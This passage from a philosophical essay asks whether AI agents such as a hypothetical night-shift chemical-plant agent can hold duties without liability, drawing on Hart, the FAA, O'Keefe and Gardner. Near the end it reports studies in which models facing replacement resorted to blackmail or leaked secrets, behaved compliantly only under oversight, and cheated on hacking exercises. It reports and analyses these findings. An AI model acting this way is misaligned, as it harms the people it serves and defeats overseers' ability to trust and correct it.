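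Porter and colleagues call it illegitimate to speak of transferring moral duties to AI, and point out that people and firms could use such talk to escape their own duties. They guard against this by marking a machine's decisions, actions and omissions with an asterisk to distinguish them from a human's.

They then propose four criteria for a good assignment. It should be as clear as possible, because people find vague responsibilities hard to carry out. It should suit the context, with effort in proportion to the need, so that safety engineers concentrate on the most harmful risks. It should be achievable, given the actor's abilities and support. For example, nobody should be assigned to take over an automated car instantaneously, because nobody can. It should not conflict with the actor's other tasks or duties, as it would if a manager told an engineer to meet a deadline that could only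 be met by delivering an unsafe product.

An assignment that fails these criteria is inappropriate, but it is still an assignment. For example, a driver who is supposed to take over instantly does have that task, and the objection is that the driver should not have been given it.

### Five cases

This section applies Hart's test and the two vocabularies to a wheel brake, an anti-skid computer, an automated driving system, and two supervisors at an imaginary chemical plant. A language-model agent supervises the plant at night. It reads the sensors and alarms, changes temperatures and flows, tells technicians what to repair, and can shut down the reactor. A human shift supervisor does the same work during the day, under the same written job description.

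| | A sphere needing attention over time? | Choice of means | Authority over people | FAA | York |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel brake | No | None | None | Requirement | Not listed as an actor |
| Anti-skid computer | Barely | Very little | None | Requirement | Not listed as an actor, unless it uses machine learning |
| Automated driving system | Yes, while it is on | Considerable | None | Requirement | Task |
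| Plant agent | Yes | Wide | Yes, if the company tells staff to follow it | Requirement | Task |
| Shift supervisor | Yes | Wide | Yes | Responsibility | Task, moral duties and legal duties |

The wheel brake is the easy case, since it has one function and no means of detecting whether it has performed it. Porter and colleagues suggest thinking of role responsibility as a responsibility to cause certain events, and a brake can at least cause a wheel to slow down. But the actors in their framework are people, institutions and AI-based systems (systems that use machine learning), and a brake is none of these. They say that the list is not exhaustive, so they could add brakes, but they would have little reason to, because AI interests them for its ability to achieve goals without a complete set of instructions.

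The anti-skid computer does a little of what Goodin requires, because it checks the wheel speeds and changes the brake pressure when a wheel starts to lock. But if a valve sticks, the computer cannot find another way to stop the aircraft. Its sphere of attention is also very small, covering a few wheels for less than a minute at a time. Hart would probably have grouped it with the soldier presenting arms.

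The automated driving system's role starts to sound like a job. *What's my role?*, from the same York group, gives the system task responsibility for "executing the dynamic driving task whilst activated". Like an officer's watch at sea, this task covers everything that comes up between two points in time, so nobody could list in advance everything the system will have to do. It chooses its own speed, lane and following distance, and if a camera fails it may be able to slow down or pull over.

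The plant agent does everything on Goodin's list. If a coolant pump is failing, the agent can notice, start the spare, send a technician to the failing one and check an hour later that the temperature has come down. If Hart's test were only about complexity and sustained attention, the agent would pass it as easily as the day supervisor.

The York criteria also give different results for the two supervisors, starting with clarity. "Keep the plant safe tonight" is vague. "Shut down the reactor if it passes 200 degrees" is clear, but a simple switch could do that, so the company would not need an agent. A clearer assignment usually leaves less discretion, so the assignments most like a captain's do worst on this first criterion. Porter and colleagues ask only that the assignment be as clear as possible, which allows broad ones, but an engineer can't rely on the agent to work out what a broad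 assignment leaves unstated, as an experienced supervisor would.

Suitability to context is easier to apply to machines than to people, because someone can switch a machine off outside the right context. California did something similar when it kept Waymo's cars off the freeways but let them continue driving elsewhere.

Whether an assignment can be achieved matters for both the human and the AI supervisor. An impossible assignment, such as the braking task with missing sensors, would be unfair only to the human.

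The fourth criterion separates them most sharply. If the company tells the human supervisor to keep up production at a temperature she knows to be dangerous, the instruction conflicts with her moral duty to the people on site, and probably with the law, so she has a reason to refuse. On the York account, the agent has no moral or legal duties, so the instruction can conflict only with another of its tasks, such as staying below a temperature limit, and somebody must have decided beforehand which task comes first. If nobody gave the agent a temperature limit, its assignment contains no conflict, and only the company has done wrong.

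### Discretion, authority and membership

Discretion does not determine whether a controller has a duty, although it is what makes the plant agent seem so unlike the brake. It increases by degrees from one case to the next, and the human supervisor has no more of it than the agent. A chess program chooses among dozens of legal moves at every turn but has no duty to its opponent. The soldier presenting arms has a duty even though he has almost no choice about how to do it. This is compatible with Goodin's argument, because he uses discretion to distinguish responsibilities from duties, and both are things that someone ought to do.

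Authority applies somewhat better to an AI controller, once two meanings of the word are separated. Control authority, in the FAA's sense, is the power to move some part of the aircraft. An anti-skid computer has enough of it to release the brakes while the pilot is still pressing the pedals, but no one thinks it outranks the pilot. Authority in Cane's sense is the standing to direct people or to act for an institution. The plant agent appears to have this as well, since a technician who ignores its instructions could lose his job.

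Traffic lights also give instructions that people have to obey, and the authority behind them belongs to the government. One could say that the authority behind the agent's instructions likewise belongs to the company. The comparison is imperfect because an engineer set the light's timing in advance, while nobody at the company chose the instruction that the agent gave the technician at three in the morning. In that respect the agent is more like a deputy. But many people, including the technician and Hart's mountaineer with the food, have duties without having authority over anyone, so authority can't be a requirement for every duty. It may still explain why a minister or a supervisor is responsible for so much.

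That leaves membership of a social practice, which is close to what Hart meant by a place in a social organisation. Whether software could have such a place depends on how the organisation is defined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* quotes two definitions. Jonathan Turner defines an institution as a complex of positions, roles, norms and values that organises human activity, and software could perhaps fill one of those positions. Rom Harré's definition requires persons to hold the roles.

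Being treated as a member cannot be enough to make the agent one, because the plant's staff could put it on the rota, give it a name and thank it at the end of the shift, and the company could do all this to make the agent look responsible. The FAA wants to prevent this confusion. Membership does not require agreeing to join, since a conscript has duties but never agreed to take them on.

A better candidate is that members can make demands on each other. The day supervisor's colleagues can insist that she answer the alarms, and she can insist that they tell her about the leaking valve before they go home. If the company cuts her maintenance budget and then complains about the leaks, she has a grievance. So does the mountaineer with the maps if his friend forgets the food. A programmer could make the plant agent refuse to start a shift until somebody fixed the valve. If the company overrode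 that refusal, it might endanger its staff, but few people would think it had wronged the agent.

This separates the last two rows of the table, which discretion and authority do not. However, something could conceivably have duties without having any claims on others. It would be a strange member of an organisation, but that does not make it impossible. Anyone who wants to exclude the agent altogether has to rely on the first part of Hart's definition, that the holder of a role is a person, and explain why being a person matters. The York group's answer is that persons act voluntarily.

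### Do the FAA and the York group disagree?

An engineer who followed the FAA's principle would change the earlier sentence "the driving software is responsible for detecting closures" to "the driving software shall detect closures". A follower of the York framework could keep the original sentence, note that the responsibility is a task, and add an asterisk. So far they differ only in wording, since both would agree that the software has no moral or legal duty, that nobody can hold it to account, and that one must look for a person or a firm instead.

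However, words can affect how people think and act, and the FAA's case depends on this. The agency believes that human-centred language gives pilots a false picture of how automation fails and lets people lose track of who is responsible. Researchers could test these claims, for example by describing the same autopilot to one group of pilots as a copilot and to another as a system, then comparing how soon each group notices a fault. If the FAA is right, an asterisk is weak protection, because it only helps people who know the notation and will probably be lost when someone copies the sentence into an email.

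One substantive difference is that the FAA puts everything from a brake to an autonomous flight system in a single category, whereas the York framework classes AI-based systems separately, as actors. An investigator using the York framework can therefore ask whether an AI system's task was achievable and, separately, whether the people who assigned it did their duty. The FAA's approach can handle the same facts, but an investigator using it would describe an impossible task as a bad requirement and turn directly to the designer.

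The other difference concerns failures that are nobody's fault. Suppose a developer follows every standard and tests thoroughly, but the driving software still misses a closure that no reasonable engineer could have foreseen. The software has not met its requirement. Since the FAA holds the designer responsible for the system meeting its requirements, the designer has not fulfilled that responsibility, just as a captain has not if a freak wave sinks a well-run ship. In the York framework, the software has failed at its task, but this doesn't settle whether any human has breached a duty, because a duty of care requires only what a reasonable person would do. Porter and colleagues recognise that the law also contains absolute duties, which can be breached despite every effort, so they could agree with the FAA in a particular case, but they wouldn't assume a breach from the start. Neither view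 implies that the designer deserves blame.

The FAA's vocabulary is harder to apply when the job is broad. Its 2025 framework requires autonomous automation to "reliably identify and execute appropriate behaviors for all possible operational conditions". This is a requirement in form, but like Goodin's responsibilities, it specifies a result and leaves the means open. A tester can measure whether an aircraft starts to slow down within two seconds, but no one can test for appropriate behaviour in all possible conditions. Calling this a requirement keeps the duty with the designer, as the FAA intends, but it makes the designer answer for judgements the system will make in situations nobody has thought of.

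A safety file can easily combine the two vocabularies. An engineer can write that the software shall detect closures and that a named team is responsible for making sure it does. The team then has a supervisory responsibility much like the commander's, but over software instead of troops. It would have to confirm that the detection works, keep checking once the cars are on the road, and change the software or withdraw the cars if the detection fails. An investigator could fault the team for not doing any one of these things, even if the software had never missed a closure.

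## Can there be a duty without liability for breaking it?

The FAA and the York group both argue that software has no duties because of what it is like. The three conflicting claims about responsibility and liability also provide a shorter argument for the same conclusion.

(1) Nothing has a duty unless it is liable for breaking it.

(2) AI agents cannot be liable.

(3) So AI agents have no duties.

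If (1) and (2) are true, a company cannot give an AI agent a safety duty and keep the liability for itself.

Present law supports (2). Mukherjee and Chang (2026) explain in *Operational Agency* that an AI system is property and so cannot be sued, and Idaho and Utah have passed statutes denying AI legal personhood. But they infer that AI systems incur no liability because they bear no duties, whereas the argument above goes from no liability to no duties. Relying on both inferences would be circular, so (1) needs independent support. It could be called the sanction premise, because it makes exposure to a sanction part of what a duty is.

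### Bentham, Austin and Kelsen

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham thought most talk of duties was obscure and could be clarified by tracing it to pain. He held that a person has a legal duty to do something when the law makes them punishable for not doing it, and that nobody would have an idea of duty without the idea of punishment. His follower John Austin defined laws as commands, backed by threats, from a sovereign whom most people habitually obey. According to *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, the fifth chapter of Hart's *The Concept of Law* (1961), Austin defined an obligation by the chance that someone who disobeys will suffer for it.

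If a duty exists only where there is a penalty for breaking it, as Bentham held, then we can check whether someone has a duty. Anyone can look up the penalty for driving through a construction closure, even if people would otherwise argue for years about whether there is a duty not to. This view also separates duties from advice, since a patient who ignores his doctor's suggestion to exercise faces no penalty and so breaks no duty. It has a further advantage for AI agents. If a company wrote a hundred safety duties into an agent's job description but nobody faced a penalty when they were broken, a follower of Bentham could reply that the company had not created any duties.

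The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen went further. In the extreme theory that Hart discusses in *The Variety of Laws*, an earlier chapter of the same book, the law directs officials to punish murderers but does not forbid murder itself. Every genuine law has the form "if anyone does X, apply sanction Y", and a citizen's duty is to avoid doing anything that triggers the sanction.

Kelsen's formula supports (1) less than it seems to, because it does not require the sanction to fall on whoever did X. "If a driving system enters a closure, fine the manufacturer" fits the formula. Kelsen accepted this consequence for human beings, and distinguished the person whose conduct sets off a sanction from the person who suffers it. So on his theory, a duty requires a sanction, but the sanction need not fall on whoever has the duty.

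In *Coercive Enforcement and a Positivist Theory of Legal Obligation*, the philosopher Himma (2012) argues that the authorisation of coercion is part of what makes a citizen's legal obligation an obligation. A legal system authorises coercion when its officials may lawfully use it against people who fail to comply, whether or not they do. A thief whom nobody catches still has a duty not to steal, because the police and courts had the authority to act against him.

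One might object that officials may punish a thief because he broke a duty, so the duty must come first. Himma coherently replies that the general authority to punish helps make the rule binding, and the binding rule then justifies punishing this particular thief. But Himma describes coercion as something officials use against the one who failed to comply, and when a Waymo car breaks a traffic law, California has authority to act against the company. His theory would therefore probably give the duty to Waymo.

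### Hart's gunman

Hart begins his reply with the example of a gunman who orders a man to hand over his money and threatens to shoot him if he refuses. The man was obliged to hand it over, but nobody would say that he had an obligation to. Pomona College's *Hart's Criticisms of Austin and the Realists* describes this distinction as what Hart considered his best point against Austin.

Saying that the gunman's victim was obliged to pay mainly describes his beliefs and motives, since he expected serious harm and paid to avoid it. If the gunman had only threatened to pinch him, we would not say he was obliged. An obligation does not depend on what anyone expects. A man has a duty to report for military service even if he is certain that nobody will ever find out whether he did. He still has the duty if he stays at home, whereas "he was obliged to report" normally implies that he went.

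Austin could answer that the real likelihood of punishment matters, not the man's expectations. Hart replies that people can say, without contradicting themselves, that a man had a duty to report but was in no danger because he had bribed the police. That statement would make no sense if "duty" meant "likely to suffer".

Hart thinks the more fundamental problem is that a breach is a reason for punishing someone, not only a sign that punishment will follow. He imagines an observer who watches a traffic signal and notes that cars tend to stop when it turns red. The observer may predict this behavior very well, but he has missed that drivers treat the red light as a reason to stop and as grounds for complaint against those who don't. Hart calls this the internal point of view, the outlook of people who use a rule as a standard for their own conduct and everyone else's. A judge has to take it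 too. If a duty were only a prediction of what the court would do, a judge asking whether the defendant had a duty would be trying to forecast her own decision.

Hart argues, against Kelsen, that the criminal law works mainly outside the courts. People learn the rules, see that the rules apply to them, and comply, and officials step in only when this fails. Kelsen's theory treats laws as instructions to officials, which is like claiming that the rules of cricket are all instructions to the umpire and the scorer. It also makes a fine hard to tell from a tax. Officials are instructed to collect money in both cases, but only a fine is for doing something wrong. Hart admits that the difference can fade when fines are so small that people pay them cheerfully. Waymo's parking fines in San Francisco may be close to that point, although each ticket still records a breach of a rule, which a tax bill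 does not.

Hart adds that a criminal rule without its penalty would still be an intelligible standard of behaviour, though he allows that someone might refuse to call it a law. Himma can still defend his view here, because it concerns only legal obligation, and a rule with no authorised penalty may be only a recommendation in official language. But Himma applies his theory only to citizens. For the duties of officials he relies on Hart, who explains them by the officials' own acceptance of the rules that identify the law. So even this improved sanction premise does not cover everyone who has a legal duty.

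Hart concedes that duties in general need some pressure behind them. He thinks there would be little point in speaking of people's obligations unless sanctions usually followed breaches, just as "he is out" would be an odd thing to say in a cricket match where umpires never sent anyone off. He also thinks duties differ from rules of etiquette in the seriousness of the social pressure behind them, which need not involve a court and may be no more than disapproval or guilt. But he denies that each duty needs a penalty for its holder. A swindler who skips town without paying his rent still had an obligation to pay, even if he felt no pressure to do so.

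### What Hohfeld meant by liability

In 1913, the American legal scholar Wesley Hohfeld published a vocabulary that makes it easier to describe a duty whose holder nobody can sue. A ferry passenger, for example, has a claim that the ferry company carry her with reasonable care, and the company has a duty to her to do so. For Hohfeld, the claim and the duty are the same relation, described first from the passenger's side and then from the company's.

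A power is the ability to change someone's legal position by one's own act, and the person whose position can be changed has a liability. If the company carelessly injures the passenger, she has a power to sue it, and filing suit puts it under a new duty to respond in court. A party has an immunity when nobody has the power to change its position in some respect. If a statute barred passengers from suing ferry companies, this company would have an immunity from her suit.

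In the argument about AI agents, "liable" refers to Hart's liability responsibility, which differs from Hohfeld's "liability". A person has a Hohfeldian liability if her legal position can be changed, which may have nothing to do with wrongdoing. For example, a citizen whom a court can summon for jury service has a Hohfeldian liability even if she has done nothing wrong.

In Hohfeld's terms, an immunity removes the liability to a lawsuit but not the duty. The ferry company still owes its passenger reasonable care, and still breaches that duty if its captain is careless, even though the passenger cannot sue. Hohfeld's scheme also allows something to have duties without having any claims, since the passenger's claim against the company does not depend on the company having claims against her.

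This shows that the idea of a duty without liability is consistent, but not that any such duties exist. Bentham's followers could accept all of Hohfeld's definitions and still insist that a claim the passenger cannot enforce is not a claim, and that the statute abolished the company's duty along with her ability to sue. Answering them requires looking at people who have immunity from liability.

### A king, a diplomat and a judge

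Cullen O'Keefe writes in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (2025) that the King of England may be immune from prosecution, but we can still call his actions lawful or unlawful by asking what would follow if he were not immune. Bentham was less willing to describe rulers this way. *A Fragment on Government* (1776) argues that unless an express convention limits a supreme body's authority, that authority has no definite bounds, so calling anything the body does illegal is "an abuse of language".

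Hart points out that an absolute monarch may be exempt from the laws he makes, and that whether a law covers its maker is a question of interpretation. If one king is exempt from the speed limit and another is only immune from prosecution, and both speed through a village, only the immune king breaks the law, though no court can try him for it. Bentham's supreme body resembles the exempt king, while a modern constitutional monarch has at least some duties like the immune king's. Nobody is liable for what such a monarch does in person. In Britain, people have been able to sue the Crown since 1947 for many wrongs committed by its servants, but "the Crown" here means the government, not the monarch.

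The king differs from an AI agent because his immunity protects someone who could otherwise be liable. If Parliament abolished that immunity, a court could fine him immediately, and he would have the money to pay and understand why he was being fined. Nobody can sue an AI agent either, but if a legislature lifted that bar and did nothing else, the agent would have no money to pay damages.

A diplomat is a clearer case, because the duty and the immunity come from the same document. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations (1961) gives diplomats immunity from the host country's criminal courts and also states that they have a duty to respect its laws. If (1) were true, the treaty would contradict itself. A diplomat who drives drunk and hits a cyclist has broken that duty, although the local courts cannot try him.

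A defender of (1) could reply that the diplomat is still indirectly liable, because his own government can waive his immunity or prosecute him at home, and the host country can expel him. But if the accident is on Monday and his government waives his immunity on Friday, the local court can then convict him of having driven drunk on Monday. That makes sense only if he already had the duty on Monday, when he was not yet liable to that court. No similar step would put an AI agent on trial. The firm that owns it can accept or dispute the blame, but the agent has no immunity for the firm to waive.

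Judges in the United States are immune from claims for damages over their judicial acts, even when they act badly. In the 1970s an Indiana judge approved a mother's request to have her fifteen-year-old daughter sterilised. He held no hearing and appointed nobody to speak for the girl, and her doctors told her they were removing her appendix. When she found out and sued, the Supreme Court ruled in *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978) that the judge was immune. He still owed her a fair procedure, and it would be strange to conclude otherwise just because he did not have to pay her damages for denying her one.

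Judges also pose a problem within Kelsen's theory. If all laws are orders to officials to apply sanctions, then a second official must punish any official who ignores the order, a third must punish the second for failing to do so, and so on up to an official whom nobody can punish. Hart notes that officials who disregard such orders often cannot in fact be punished. If a sanction theorist replies that the last official is only permitted to punish, then a final court that freed murderers for its own amusement would breach no duty.

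In other cases the law moves the liability to somebody else. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) mentions the Westfall Act of 1988, under which the United States replaces a federal employee as the defendant in most civil suits over acts within the employee's job. A postal driver who carelessly hits a pedestrian has broken a duty of care, and the government pays. A company would have the same arrangement with an AI agent that had its own safety duty.

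The resemblance is weaker on the employee's side. The driver knows that the government can sack him for careless driving. Lawyers also defend official immunities by arguing that people decide badly when they fear being sued. An AI agent without this fear would not need the protection.

The immune king, the diplomat, the judge and the postal driver each have a duty that they can break without being liable to the person they harm. These cases refute (1) if "liable" means liable to be sued by that person in that case. They do not refute a looser version of (1), because all four are open to disapproval and most could lose their posts.

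### The slave who commanded a ship

Roman shipowners sometimes put a slave in command. A merchant who made a contract with a ship's master in a distant port had little time to find out whether the master was free, and a slave could not be sued on a contract. Roman magistrates therefore created the *actio exercitoria*, which let the merchant sue the ship's operator. If the master had acted within the terms of his appointment, the operator owed the full amount. Mukherjee and Chang describe related actions on land. An owner who had ordered a slave to make a deal was fully liable for it. If the slave was instead trading with a *peculium*, a fund the owner had given him to manage, the owner was liable only up to the fund's value.

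Suppose the ship's master, a slave, promises to deliver wine to Ostia by June, then sells it in Naples. The operator, who may also be his owner, is liable and must pay the merchant. Roman jurists held that a slave's contracts also created a "natural" obligation for the slave himself. No court would enforce it against him, but if he gained his freedom and then paid the merchant, he could not demand the money back on the ground that he had never owed it. The slave therefore had a weak duty of his own, for which only somebody else was liable.

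This is the closest historical precedent for a ship whose AI agent has the duty and whose owner has the liability. It is an uncomfortable precedent because the master was a human being who could understand a promise, yet the law denied him the standing of a person and then had to create a way for merchants to collect what they were owed. We can explain why firms pay for the failures of software without supposing that the software has been similarly wronged.

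Slaves were also generally subject to liability. Their owners could beat them, and a slave who committed a theft or an assault remained liable for it after gaining his freedom. But slaves lacked rights, and O'Keefe and colleagues call them the "troublesome historical exception" to the rule that those with legal duties also have rights. They include the example for completeness and reject it as a model.

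### Legal actors

O'Keefe and colleagues nevertheless propose that the law should give AI agents duties without necessarily giving them rights. They have in mind agents that can do any task on a computer as well as a human expert. They call an agent a "legal actor" if the law treats some actions as the agent's own and imposes duties on it. A legal person would also have rights.

They argue that an entity can have legal duties without matching rights, since some entities already have rights without matching duties. The law protects young children, people in comas, corpses and some rivers, but gives them fewer duties than a competent adult or none at all, because something can be worth protecting even if it cannot reason about other people's rights. An AI agent could be in the opposite position. If it can work out what the law requires and adjust its behaviour, the law can give it a duty to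 do so, whether or not it has any interests to protect.

They answer the objection that AI is only a tool with the example of a knife. After a stabbing, we blame the person who used the knife. But if a knife could perceive that someone was about to commit murder with it, and could retract its own blade, they think it would be reasonable to require it to do so. The example is less decisive than it looks, because some table saws already stop their blades on contact with skin, and nobody thinks the saw has a duty, only that its maker has a duty to build it properly. For the argument to work, the knife would have to differ from the saw by retracting because it recognised the act as murder and murder is illegal.

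This proposal does not depend on punishing the agent. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about agents that obey the law only when disobedience would get their owners into trouble. They compare such agents with the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who cares about the law only for its penalties. They want developers to build agents that refuse illegal instructions, and they would give developers and users a separate obligation to ensure that agents do so. Hart had asked why legal theory should attend to the bad man more than to the "puzzled man", who is willing to do what the law requires if someone tells him what it is. An agent that worked as O'Keefe and colleagues hope would be like the puzzled man, because it would need to know the rule and the penalty would not affect whether it complied.

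In his later essay, O'Keefe considers a "fictive approach" that would get the same results without giving the agent any duties. He writes that saying AIs should follow the law is currently a bit like saying cows should, since no laws apply to them. On the fictive approach, "the AI broke the law" is shorthand for "the AI did something that would have been illegal if a human had done it". O'Keefe prefers the "actual approach", in which the law imposes the duty on the AI itself, so "the AI broke the law" can be true in the same sense as "Jane Doe broke the law".

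Legislators have so far preferred the fictive wording. California's and New York's laws on frontier AI both refer to conduct that would be a crime, such as murder or extortion, if a human committed it (Kolt 2026, *Superintelligence and Law*). Kolt argues that AI agents become "de facto subjects of law" once they take consequential actions, whatever their legal status, because their behaviour either complies with the law or violates it. By that test, a driverless lorry rolling downhill after its brakes fail would also be a subject of law, because its speed either complies with the limit or exceeds it. This is a description of behaviour from the outside, like that of Hart's observer at the traffic light, and it does not establish a duty.

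O'Keefe's strongest reason for actual duties is that comparing an AI agent with a human may not work. An agent might deal with hundreds of people at once, copy itself and delegate work to the copies, or erase its own memory. A jury would struggle to decide whether a human who did these things would have been negligent. The fictive approach also fails for laws written specially for AI, since a human could not break a limit on how many copies of itself an agent may run at once. Finally, a rule that makes employers pay for their employees' wrongs normally applies only if an employee has done something wrong, so applying it to an AI agent's owner seems to require that the agent had a duty and broke it.

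These are reasons of convenience, and a legislature could deal with most of them by other means. It could order companies to limit the number of copies, for example. Mukherjee and Chang would have courts examine an agent's pursuit of goals, its predictions and its safety features as evidence about the people who built and used it. That requires no duty on the agent's part. (They also define legal personhood as the capacity to have rights or duties, so by their definition a legal actor would already be a person.)

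O'Keefe uses the king to support the fictive approach, since we judge the king's conduct by imagining it without his immunity. But a king who is immune and not exempt is already the kind of being the speed limit is meant for, so we imagine away only his protection from the courts. With an AI agent, the fictive approach imagines a human in the agent's place. One can therefore hold that the king's duty is real and the agent's is a fiction.

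Hernandez Delgado (2025) argues in *The Law-Following AI Framework* that the concept of a legal actor is coherent because the law already recognises similar entities. Spain has entities without legal personality, such as investment funds, that have their own tax number and assets and can be sued or fined. Britain has authorised unit trusts, in which a manager and a trustee run a fund that is not a company. An AI agent could have a similar fund, perhaps money reserved for its computing costs, from which a court could take damages.

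These examples support O'Keefe and colleagues on personhood, but they are not cases of duty without liability. A Spanish fund that breaks a rule is liable for the breach. If lawmakers copied this arrangement for AI agents, they would make (2) false and could leave (1) as it is. People also make every decision in these examples. An investment fund's managers understand its duty, so nobody has to ask whether the fund itself does.

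Hernandez Delgado's main criticism is that developers do not know how to make an agent that keeps following the law when nobody is checking. In experiments that Anthropic published in 2025, researchers placed 16 AI models in simulated companies and threatened them with replacement or put them in conflict with their employer. In at least some runs, models from every major developer resorted to harmful acts such as blackmail or leaking secrets. Direct instructions not to do so reduced this behavior but did not eliminate it. Hernandez Delgado warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys the law during testing and stops when oversight weakens.

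This is a serious objection to relying on such agents, but it does not make their duties incoherent. Holmes's bad man also behaves better when he is watched, and he has the same legal duties as everyone else. If anything, calling an agent's compliance performative presupposes a standard that the agent is only pretending to meet. The experiments may, however, affect the claim that law can guide these agents at all, which O'Keefe and colleagues need for their argument.

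*Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports two further objections to the proposal. Some participants feared that giving duties to AI agents would deflect attention from developers. It could, although the Westfall Act shows that one party can have a duty while another is clearly the one to sue. Others argued that deciding fairly whether an agent had broken the law would require giving it some rights, such as a right to counsel, an appeal or a defence. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues accept this. But such rights exist largely to prevent unjust punishment. If only the company will pay, the company needs the lawyer, and it can argue that the agent acted reasonably. The objection is much stronger if the court can punish the agent.

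### A duty has to reach someone

The sanction premise could hold in its looser form, in which "liable" covers blame and criticism as well as lawsuits. The king, the diplomat, the judge, the postal driver and the slave shipmaster would all satisfy it, and it fits Hart's remark that disapproval may be the only pressure behind a duty. But then (2) is no longer obvious, because people criticise AI agents every day. Someone who accepts (2) will answer that swearing at a chatbot is not blaming it, since blame is for someone who can understand it. Because that answer does not depend on penalties, it suggests replacing (1) with a different premise, that nothing has a duty unless the duty can be addressed to it.

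People who disagree about sanctions have reason to accept the new premise. Hart describes the criminal law as relying on people to understand its rules and apply them to themselves. Himma, who thinks that coercion helps to create legal obligations, also holds that an obligation gives the person who has it a reason to act regardless of what they want. O'Keefe and colleagues would impose duties on AI agents, but not on an ordinary knife, because the agents can respond to legal reasoning. The premise also gives the right results in the cases. Someone could have told the king to slow down, or told the judge to hear the girl first, and each could have seen that the instruction was meant for him, which a wheel brake cannot do.

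The holder of a duty must be able to understand it at some time, but not at every moment. The unconscious captain from Hart's ship still has his duties, even though nobody can address him in his coma, because he understood them when he took command and the mate can remind him of them if he wakes. An infant who inherits a ship cannot yet understand such duties, so she can be liable for the damage it does without having failed in any duty.

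A language-model agent is harder to classify than any of these. An operator can give it the rule in plain English, and it can restate the rule, apply it to a new case and refuse an instruction that conflicts with it. It is addressed by the rule only if it has the understanding and self-control that being addressed requires, and it is unclear what those require. If the rule is merely an input that changes its output, the agent has no duties, even if a legislature gives it a bank account and fines it for every mistake.

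## Do AI agents have the capacities that responsibility presupposes?

An AI agent that supervises a chemical plant at night could lack the capacity for responsibility in two ways. It might do the job badly, missing alarms or ordering the wrong repair. Or it might do the job very well and still not be something anyone could fairly blame when a tank overflowed. A company choosing a supervisor cares mostly about reliability, but a technician burned in an accident also wants to know who deserves the blame.

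An AI agent's safety record does not show whether it is fit for blame, because reliability and fitness for blame can each exist without the other. A guide dog may lead its owner across the same junction for eight years without a mistake, yet nobody would think it deserved blame if it made one. The drunken captain in Hart's story is very bad at his job, but he is to blame because he was sane and could have stayed sober.

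Hart's capacity responsibility is the ability to understand, reason and control one's conduct, and it bears on whether a person is fit to be blamed. Hart regarded these abilities as psychological facts about a person that illness could impair without removing, so an AI agent might have them in part. A language-model agent can restate a rule and write out the considerations on each side, which looks like understanding and deliberation. Critics doubt that the agent understands what it writes, and Hart, who had human beings in mind, gave no test for understanding.

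### Answering with reasons

The legal philosopher John Gardner (2008) offers something closer to a test in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*. He argues that the basic kind of responsibility is the ability to answer for oneself by giving one's reasons, or answerability. A person can justify what she did by showing that she had good enough reasons for it. She can also offer an excuse, admitting that the act was wrong but arguing that she had good reason to be as frightened or confused as she was.

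For Gardner, this kind of responsibility requires only that a person can offer reasons for what they did, not that the reasons are good. A driver who ran a red light because he was late for dinner has a poor justification, but he can still offer a reason that anyone can understand.

Some true explanations give no reasons. If a gust of wind blows a cyclist into a pedestrian, she can explain what caused the collision, but she had no reason for it. In Gardner's example, A hits B, and B topples onto C. B, like a falling fridge, has no reason for knocking C over. If the blow instead provokes B to knock C over because he mistakes C for A, B has acted for a reason, and C can ask him what it was.

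An engineer asked why a Waymo car drove into a construction closure would probably talk about sensors, maps and training data. This explains what the car did only by its causes, as we would with a fridge. A language-model agent could instead give an answer that has the form of a reason, such as "I went in because the cones seemed to mark off the other lane". On Gardner's account, what matters is whether the position of the cones guided the agent as a reason or merely caused its output, and we cannot tell which from the sentence alone.

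Gardner also argues that nobody can confer this ability. A legislature could order its courts to treat babies as answerable, but this would only create a fiction, because rules can govern only those who can use a rule as a reason. O'Keefe wants the law to give AI agents actual duties instead of fictional ones, but if Gardner is right, any duties the law gives an agent that cannot be guided by reasons are fictional too.

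Gardner treats acting on reasons and giving them afterwards as one ability. In people the two usually go together, though less reliably than most of us assume. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described how shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to pick the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when explaining the choice. In an AI agent, acting on reasons and giving them could be completely separate. A language model might produce an action by one process and a plausible reason for it by another, and a listener would notice nothing wrong.

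### Could the agent have done otherwise?

Porter and colleagues deny that AI systems are moral agents because AI systems do not act voluntarily. They consider a person the author of an outcome if she caused it, could in practice have chosen not to (she was not under duress, for example), and could have foreseen it. They think it is then reasonable to ask for her reasons, which is close to Gardner's view. They leave capacity responsibility out of their framework because they assume that the people in it have normal capacities and they have already excluded AI systems. An investigator therefore cannot use the framework to find out whether a particular AI agent has these capacities.

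The claim that an AI system cannot choose to act differently could mean that a model with the same weights, input and random numbers will always give the same output. That is broadly true, but the present state of a human brain may also determine what it does next, and many philosophers think people would still be responsible for their actions if it did. The claim could also mean that nothing an AI system does amounts to choosing. That would rule out responsibility for AI systems, but it nearly assumes this conclusion, so it is a weak argument for it.

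Other philosophers deny that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise. Harry Frankfurt argued for this in 1969 with a kind of example that others have since varied many times. Suppose a man decides to poison his neighbour. A scientist has secretly put a device in his brain that would force him to go ahead if he wavered. He never wavers, so the device does nothing. He could not have done otherwise, yet he acted for his own reasons and is to blame.

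John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza built on such cases in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They ask whether the process that led to an action is responsive to reasons. It is if, when the same process operates with different reasons present, the person would recognise those reasons in an intelligible pattern and sometimes act on them. A night supervisor who ignores an alarm because she is absorbed in a novel would have got up if somebody had shouted "fire", so she meets this test. A man having a seizure fails it because he would not have stopped for any reason. Fischer and Ravizza don't require people to act on every good reason, because then nobody who did wrong would be responsible.

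Researchers can run this test more easily on an AI agent than on a person, because they can repeat a situation exactly and change only the reasons. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) came close to doing this. It tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions and checked all 1,518 runs for cheating, such as looking up a published solution. One set told the models to solve the exercise legitimately. The strictest set also listed the prohibited methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure.

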